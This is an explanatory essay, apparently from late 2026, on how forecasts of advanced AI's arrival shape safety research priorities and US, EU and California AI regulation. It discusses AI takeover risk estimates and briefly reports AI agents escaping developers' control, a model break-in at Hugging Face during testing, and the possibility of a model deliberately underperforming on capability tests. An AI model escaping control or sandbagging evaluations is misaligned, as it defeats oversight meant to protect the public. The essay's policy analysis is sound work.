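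A greater risk makes safety research more urgent only if the research can still reduce that risk. If an AI built in 2027 would almost certainly take over no matter what researchers did, preparing for 2027 would achieve almost nothing. The risk in 2027 might also be lower than people assume. Today's models learn from human writing and so acquire a good understanding of what people value, while later systems might be trained from scratch to win at something, as some game-playing programs have been. MacAskill and Taylor mention this possibility but still think longer timelines are safer overall.

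Later dates give the safety field time to grow. According to the Forethought note, the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Researchers would also understand the problem better. Some dangers, including the use of AI to stage a coup, have been analysed in depth only in the last few years. But other people's spending on safety would grow as well, so a group with six times the money might still matter less than it does now.

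Money and people also differ in how quickly they can be put to use. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate the list would take four to eight years. A large donation could speed this up only as fast as METR could hire and train people. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think that experienced people who can start now have the most leverage if advanced AI arrives soon, while donors have more if it arrives closer to 2035. By then donors might also be able to pay for AI systems to do research, and could fund thousands as easily as ten.

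### What avoiding a takeover would save

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future it saves is a good one. MacAskill and Taylor think most arguments about leverage leave this out. They treat the value of work against takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover.

They estimate that value as the chance of avoiding four kinds of failure, each assuming that people have avoided the ones above it. Extreme concentration of power here means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.

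| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered disease | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between groups | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
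| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

(Taylor's four percentages for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would still leave 2045 last.)

The top row shows that the total danger hardly falls with a later date, because it mostly shifts from an American lead to a Chinese one. Taylor puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over everyone else at 85% for 2027 and 55% for 2035, and the chance that China does at 10% and 30%. If China gains the advantage, Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. If the United States does, Taylor puts the chance of a coup at 22% for 2027 but only 10% for 2035, because a slower takeoff gives institutions time to react. The danger from an American lead is therefore about 19 percentage points for 2027 and 5 for 2035, and the danger from a Chinese lead is about 5 and 15.

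Leaving aside how likely each date is, on Taylor's figures someone should prepare for advanced AI in 2027 instead of 2035 if they could cut takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 case (0.27 / 0.21 ≈ 1.29). On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. So a person who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. To prefer 2045 to 2035, they would need to cut it by 93% more in the 2045 case on Taylor's figures, or 58% more on MacAskill's.

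MacAskill and Taylor don't put much trust in these numbers and call several of them illegible guesses. The multiplication is more reliable than any of its inputs. Before the exercise, they thought the future would probably be worth more on longer timelines, since a world with AI in 2027 seemed so chaotic. Afterwards, they said they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on another day. Both ranked 2035 first, but this is only weak evidence for it, because they used the same model and discussed the considerations with each other.

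Other work aims to make the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing coups. Such work matters only if humanity keeps control, so it is worth more if AI arrives at a later date, when takeover is less likely. If, hypothetically, the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% for AI arriving in 2027 and 80% for 2035, the same improvement would be worth a third more in 2035. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people who do such work to prepare for dates more than ten years away.

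### A worked example

Leverage still has to be combined with the probability of each date. In this illustration, the probabilities and the reductions in risk are invented, and the values of the future come from Taylor. Each row describes a separate project that helps only if AI arrives at the date in that row.

| Date | Probability | Cut in takeover risk | Value of the future | Leverage | Score |
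|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 1.5 points | 0.21 | 0.315 | 0.095 |
| 2035 | 40% | 1.0 points | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.108 |
| 2045 | 30% | 0.5 points | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.021 |

A project's leverage is the amount it reduces risk multiplied by the value of the future, and its score is its leverage multiplied by the probability that advanced AI arrives on the date the project assumes. Leverage is highest for the 2027 project, but the 2035 project scores highest because that arrival date is more likely.

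Small changes would reverse this result. Moving three percentage points of probability from 2035 to 2027 gives scores of 0.104 for 2027 and 0.100 for 2035. Raising the cut in risk for 2027 from 1.5 points to 1.75 would also be enough. If the three futures were equally valuable, the 2027 project would score higher with no other change, so the result depends on estimates that MacAskill and Taylor distrust. On MacAskill's values, the 2035 project's lead is a little harder to reverse, since the probability of 2027 would have to reach about 36%.

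The 30% chance for 2027 might have looked high in January 2026. It looks less so after November, when Lifland and colleagues named 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who now gave 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 a 30% chance would get scores of 0.158 and 0.081, which favor the early date by nearly two to one. They could have changed their mind about what to work on without changing their view of leverage.

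Scores this close are also a poor reason to put everyone on one project. Even if the first researcher should prepare for AI arriving in 2035, the best ideas for that date get used up first, so the next researcher may do more good preparing for 2027.

### Projects that take years

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that people who work on AI risk undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or an organisation, writing a book, finishing a PhD or rising through a government. Most of these do less good than quicker projects over three years, but can do far more over ten because their benefits compound. For example, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to ask people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

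Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might come too soon for the book to matter. He later considered another book and again thought there wasn't time. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, publication and at least a year for people to read it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

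The same calculation works for any forecast. A slow project with a chance q of finishing in time beats a quick one if it would do more than 1/q times as much good. At 80% it must do more than 1.25 times as much good, at 50% more than twice as much, and at 20% more than five times as much. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a project lasting five to ten years would remain someone's best option about half the time, even after allowing for the chance that advanced AI arrives early.

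Ord's examples are all successes, which makes the case look stronger than it is. Many people have written books that nobody read or tried to found fields that never grew, and the average should include their projects too. Ord also acknowledges that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work today. In some cases, he thinks this neglect matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

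One commenter under the essay accepted most of it but still thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argued that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late. A team that learns to monitor today's models will still have its skills in 2035, but a ten-year project that is only half finished in 2028 may be useless.

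In the worked example, the 2027 project would match the 2035 project if it also cut takeover risk by just an eighth of a point in the 2035 case. But the 2035 project may also remain useful if AI arrives later. If it were as useful in 2045 as a project designed for that date, its score would rise to 0.129, and the 2027 project would need to cut the risk by about a third of a point in the 2035 case to match it. That still seems achievable for a research team, but less so for a policy written around today's leading companies.

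Some work that prepares for an early date can do harm if AI comes late. Another commenter objected that AI companies have used the same reasoning, arguing that AI is coming soon and so careful people should be at the frontier, and have then pushed the frontier forward. Ord worries that if people warn loudly about a particular year and it passes quietly, the public may stop listening to them. He also suggests that American limits on chip exports may do harm if AI comes late, since by 2035 China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry.

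A third commenter argued instead that more people should work on delaying AI, because the sooner it arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first. This is a real difficulty for the idea that a near date favours research. The case for delay depends on whether anyone can bring one about and on how much safer the extra time would make AI.

### Steering early, digging in late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written when few people expected AGI within a decade, Ord argued that, other things being equal, there is a reason to delay safety work. People foresee the near future better than the distant future. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. The same effort would be better directed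 if it were made later, when the danger is clear.

But Ord thought other things were not equal, and gave several reasons to start some work early:

- Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. A field that is training the wrong kind of specialist should find out in its second year, not its twentieth.
- Skills and better organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- Money and movements can grow. Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
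- Some research has to happen in sequence, as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure about this one, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on steering and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or steering was worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real or would win the subject academic respect.

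Ord's 2014 argument relied on a survey in which the median expert expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, about 25 years later. Something that grows by 20% a year becomes 95 times as large in 25 years, which makes gaining a hundred hours of research from one hour of recruiting look reasonable. Growing at that rate from now until 2038, Ord's present median, it would become about eight times as large. In three years it would grow by only 70%, and an hour of recruiting would have to be weighed against an hour of research on models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. So the advice that followed from his argument in 2014 is mostly reversed for someone who expects AI in 2027 or 2028, but much of it still holds for someone who expects it in 2045.

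### Which work gains and which loses

A nearer date raises the value of testing current models more than that of other safety research. If AI automates its own development in 2027, the systems that do it will probably resemble the ones researchers can examine today, so a fault found now may well be present in the successor. Detailed plans that use only existing safety techniques are also most valuable on short timelines, according to the Forethought note. If the date is 2045, today's test results will be only of historical interest, although the people who ran the tests will know how to design better ones.

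Foundational theory, such as a general account of how an AI comes to have aims, loses the most value when time is short. It may need many steps in sequence, and doubling the number of researchers won't halve the time. If advanced AI is a year or two away, a theory begun today will matter only if AI does most of the remaining work. If it is ten to fifteen years away, foundational theory may be the most urgent work, since it could take about that long. It also has an advantage on long timelines, because a sufficiently general result could still apply if people change how they build AI.

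Training people for this field can take months or years. Todd told Qureshi that people can move into many of the jobs within a couple of months, even without a background in AI, and that organisations are short of managers, accountants and communicators as well as researchers. Training that short makes sense even for someone who expects advanced AI in 2028. A PhD begun now would probably end after 2030, and a programme for school pupils would produce results later still. Todd also points out that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. The official has influence today but may have retired by 2040, when the graduate could be running a department, so the two could agree about the date and still be right to choose different work.

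Institution building usually becomes less valuable as the expected date moves nearer, but some of it can be quick. In September 2026 Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, and by November OpenAI had named four organisations. Political careers take longer. The Forethought note gives the example of supporting a candidate for state office, which helps most if that person has time to reach a more powerful post. A community of AI safety researchers in China would take years to develop too, and it would be more valuable if advanced AI arrived later, also because a Chinese company would then be more likely to build the system that matters.

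## How disagreement about the date shapes policy

Safety researchers can divide their work among several possible dates, but a government usually has to pass one law. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2027 wants the government to have powers it can use within months, even if they are crude, while someone who expects it in the 2040s may prefer waiting for better evidence to living with a bad law for twenty years.

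### Picking a date, or waiting for one

In his Forethought essay, Ord describes two common mistakes in policy. One is to hear that experts disagree about the date and then believe whichever date is most convenient. He thinks many government ministers would do this if an expert explained the uncertainty to them. Nobody could disprove the date they prefer, but Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

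If the chance is 20%, the mayor should pay for any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the harm it would prevent. Choosing a convenient date means treating that chance as zero. People who favour strict rules can make the opposite mistake by treating a 50% chance of advanced AI in 2027 as a certainty.

The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is gone. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to go before advanced AI arrives, and that by then only crude, hurried responses will be possible. He may be slightly too pessimistic about evidence, since METR's report on Anthropic changed many people's forecasts in November. Waiting can make sense for a government that knows what evidence it is waiting for, when that evidence should arrive, and how long it will need to act afterwards.

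Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Taking time is sensible if advanced AI is twenty years away but could be disastrous if it is one year away.

### Rules that come too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later.

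The International AI Safety Report, which many governments back, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for a sudden advance. Collingridge was mostly thinking of technologies that took decades to become entrenched, but if AI starts to improve itself quickly, governments may have only a few months to act after the first good evidence appears.

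The European Union has already had trouble with writing rules early. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators then scrambled to make the Act cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The definition in an American bill went out of date even faster. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its two main sponsors. Less than five months later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had needed less computing power than that.

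Rules written after an incident can also fail to cover it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

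In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes developing safety rules the way software companies develop products. Thorough research on AI's risks could take decades to mature, so he wants companies to adopt rough rules now, find out what is wrong with them and improve them. His main example is the if-then commitment, which requires a company to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. He asks critics to worry less about how rigorous the first version is and more about how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

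This suits companies better than legislatures. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft law that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process frustratingly slow. Companies can revise their own rules much faster, but they can also weaken rules that become expensive to follow.

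### When a forecast seems to fail

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users had expected a larger improvement. Within days, White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said their proponents had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the best models were performing about equally well. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively disproved.

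GPT-5 was only one disappointing product, so it was weak evidence for this. The takeoff in *AI 2027* was still more than a year away, and GPT-5's time horizon was roughly on METR's existing trend. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow and expect the main delays to come from adoption, so they could have held the same view if GPT-5 had been excellent.

Forecasters lost more credibility in January 2026, when newspapers reported the AI Futures Project's later dates as a retreat. The reports had some basis because the forecasts had moved, but many readers had taken 2027 for a firm prediction when the scenario was meant to illustrate an early possibility. Ord expects a similar reaction if 2027 passes without advanced AI. A forecaster who gives advanced AI a 27% chance of arriving by a certain year also gives a 73% chance that it won't, yet the public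 may treat its absence as a failed prediction.

In November the forecast dates became earlier than ever. Anyone who relaxed after the January revision should have been alarmed by the November one, since the same group made both. Yet Sacks kept opposing new rules but changed his argument. In 2025 he had said that no rapid takeoff was happening, and in 2026 he said that the proposed rules would serve the leading companies' interests. That could be true whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050, so earlier forecast dates give him no reason to drop the argument.

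Lawmakers who support regulation seem to have responded more to events than to forecasts. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that she backed the draft law because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. In September, two months before METR's report, Senator Schiff cited AI agents that had escaped their developers' control and said that the technology was advancing much faster than people had assumed (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

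The newest bills do address AI that builds its own successors, and they came out within a month of that report. But Amodei had warned of the same thing in September, so it is hard to say how much the forecasts contributed to the bills.

### Policies that both camps endorse

In July 2025 people from both camps met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised not to find any. That November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft.

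They defined strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and that does virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. All of them thought AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival in the next decade would not be normal at all. They also expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing tests within a few years, but none of them would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

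On policy, they agreed that:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine systems during and after training.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and hire technical experts to follow the industry.
- Nobody should let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn from using it.
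- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also think controls other than alignment can help manage AI's effects. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

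In 2025 everyone in the group thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later they no longer agree, because Kokotajlo and Lifland now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. None of the shared policies depended on the 2029 date, so both camps can still support them.

But most of these policies help people find out what companies are doing, and few would stop a company from doing it. An auditor can find that a system is dangerous but have no power to prevent its use. The statement doesn't say whether governments should halt development in that case, and that is the question on which disagreement about dates is hardest to avoid.

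### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. They would fix weak software, improve defences against biological attacks, protect the press and democratic institutions, and train officials who understand AI. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is safer both from criminals today and from AI agents in 2035.

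They are wary of the opposite approach, which limits powerful AI to a few licensed companies. If nearly everyone relies on two models and one has a serious flaw, the flaw affects half the country. Licensing also makes those companies more powerful, a drawback that would last for decades if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Resilience is worth building if timelines are long, because its benefits last and it doesn't depend on a forecast. It also helps on short timelines if the danger comes from people who misuse AI or from systems not much cleverer than people. But resilience measures such as offline records won't help if a superintelligence takes control of the world, so people who expect a takeover in 2028 have good reason to want something more direct.

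### The American proposals in December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December. The table also includes a proposed ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September and the outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November.

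| Proposal | Main measure | When it would act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Audits by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | During development, through reports and audits |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval of advanced models | Before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and possible limits on growth in capabilities | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
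| Sanders and Casar bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Before anyone builds it |
| Amodei's outline | Mandatory tests, embedded evaluators and a wait before new models help build their successors | At each new frontier model |

None of these proposals gives a year for AGI, but each implies something about when the danger will come. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before release, which works best if the danger comes with public use. But a company could build a superhuman AI researcher and never release it, because the system would be most valuable inside the company. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This implies that such systems are close enough to need monitoring now.

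The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the takeoff. It would let a federal centre for AI standards limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, wrote the draft with Celeste Maloy, a Republican. In a press release from Jacobs's office, Jacobs says the law would adapt as the technology changes. Beyer says in the same release that Congress must act swiftly and also get it right, though it may not be able to do both.

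The Sanders and Casar ban might take effect earlier than its supporters intend. WLRN quotes the ban's definition of superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people. The first part describes AGI as much as superintelligence, and some researchers think AGI already exists. Depending on how a court read the definition, the law could ban products already on sale or nothing for twenty years.

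Amodei's outline would limit the speed of self-improvement by barring a model much more capable than earlier ones from helping develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Casar replied that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

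President Trump opposes strict regulation mainly because he thinks it would slow American progress and help China catch up. In September he asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that could bankrupt them. He prefers voluntary commitments, including an agreement on safety principles that he called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Schiff answers that more careful companies will fall behind, so voluntary rules won't last.

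Trump's argument about China doesn't depend on AGI arriving late. If anything, it is stronger if AGI arrives soon, because a small lead might then decide who gets superintelligence first. His administration also does more to oversee AI than he suggests. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to approving models, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

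Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but not by enough to override a veto. That takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need votes from up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the new one.

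### What an 18-month delay means

Suppose the president signed both the SAFE AI Act and the Kill Switch Act on 1 March 2027, which would be very fast. The table compares their starting dates with two possible arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher, the beginning of 2028 and the beginning of 2045. It also includes the European duties for high-risk AI, which were postponed by an amendment in July 2026.

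| Measure | Start | If AI arrives in January 2028 | If AI arrives in January 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | March 2027 | 10 months early | Almost 18 years early |
| Kill Switch Act, rules due after 90 days | End of May 2027 | 7 months early | About 17½ years early |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | September 2028 | 8 months late | About 16 years early |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | December 2027 | 1 month early | About 17 years early |
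| EU high-risk duties, second group | August 2028 | 7 months late | About 16 years early |

The SAFE AI Act would have had to become law by July 2026 for its main measures to be in force by January 2028, but the draft was not published until five months later. If Trump vetoed it and Congress had to wait for a new president in January 2029, the measures would start in mid-2030 at the earliest.

If advanced AI arrives in 2045, 18 months hardly matters. The regulator could use the time to hire staff and write better standards, and Congress could amend the law several times before the technology arrived. The bigger risk would be that Congress never amended the law, and it was still written for the models of 2027.

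The European dates matter less for superintelligence than they appear to in the table. The high-risk duties mostly cover uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, while separate rules cover general-purpose models. Postponing the high-risk duties leaves job applicants without those protections for longer, but has little effect on what happens inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act allows for an early arrival, because its emergency orders would start almost at once. This is a form of hedging. Ord recommends that governments prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they will be least ready. An emergency power like this has little downside if AI comes late. But officials can use it well only if they know what is happening inside the companies, and the evaluators who would tell them might not be in place for another 18 months.

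Rob Wiblin thinks states could act faster. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he argues that any limit on recursive self-improvement must be in place within three to nine months, because full self-improvement might become possible next summer. California's governor has recommended powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap the computing power companies devote to AI doing AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through.

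Part of Wiblin's case depends on the date. He argues that AI companies couldn't move their researchers out of California within a few months to escape the rules. That is a good argument if the critical period is 2027, but if it is 2045, the companies have plenty of time to leave. California could still regulate companies that do business there, within limits, but it would have less power over research done elsewhere.

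### Triggers instead of dates

A rule can take effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability rather than on a set date. Karnofsky's if-then commitments work this way, as does part of Amodei's outline, which would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. People who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 could both vote for such a rule, since each would expect it to take effect at the right time.

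People who disagree about the date would still have to agree on how fast AI improves near the dangerous level, because protections take time to put in place. If an ability doubles every d months and a response takes L months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the response is ready. The trigger for starting the response therefore has to be that many times lower than the dangerous level.

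As an example, suppose AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of human work.

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 710 hours | About 1,410 hours |
| 18 months | About 90 hours | About 710 hours |

If the response takes 18 months, someone who expects fast progress needs it to be triggered when AI can do tasks that take a person about two weeks, while someone who expects slow progress would accept a trigger set at more than four months. A low trigger could restrict useful systems for years if progress turned out to be slow. A faster response reduces the disagreement, so a government that wants both sides to accept a trigger should prepare as much as possible beforehand.

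Triggers also need tests that still work near the threshold. METR's tasks were already too easy to show the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. A model that recognised a test might do badly on purpose to stay below the threshold.

Amodei's waiting period depends less on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. If a company normally takes 12 months to build a successor, a 90-day wait adds at most 25% to that time. If AI has cut the work to one month, the same wait makes each cycle four times as long. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect during a fast takeoff. A company could weaken it by releasing many slightly improved models, none of which counts as much more capable than the last, so somebody would have to measure the total change.

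### Chip exports

Some policies can help on one timeline and do harm on another. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are the clearest example. Amodei argues that stricter limits would preserve the American lead and let companies develop models more carefully.

A rough calculation shows how long the limits might delay China. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from early 2025, Amodei said that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. If leading American companies had 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, and nothing else mattered, China would reach each level of ability about two years after the United States, because two years of fourfold savings make up for a 16-fold shortage. With an eightfold advantage, the delay would be a year and a half. The real gap is only about seven months,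 since Chinese companies can copy what has already worked.

Even seven months could matter a great deal if AI takes over AI research in 2027. But by the 2040s, the limits on chip exports to China may have backfired by giving China a reason and enough time to build its own chip industry. Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the first limits in 2022, but had shorter timelines in mind. He adds that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, which would cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

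American policy on chip exports to China has not closely followed forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments. In November 2026 support for tighter limits grew after reports that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

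One proposal for a bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The case for the ban is strongest over the next few years, and the risk that it backfires grows with time. A ban that expired after five years unless Congress renewed it would give almost the same protection if advanced AI arrives soon, and Congress would have to reassess China's chip industry before renewing the ban.
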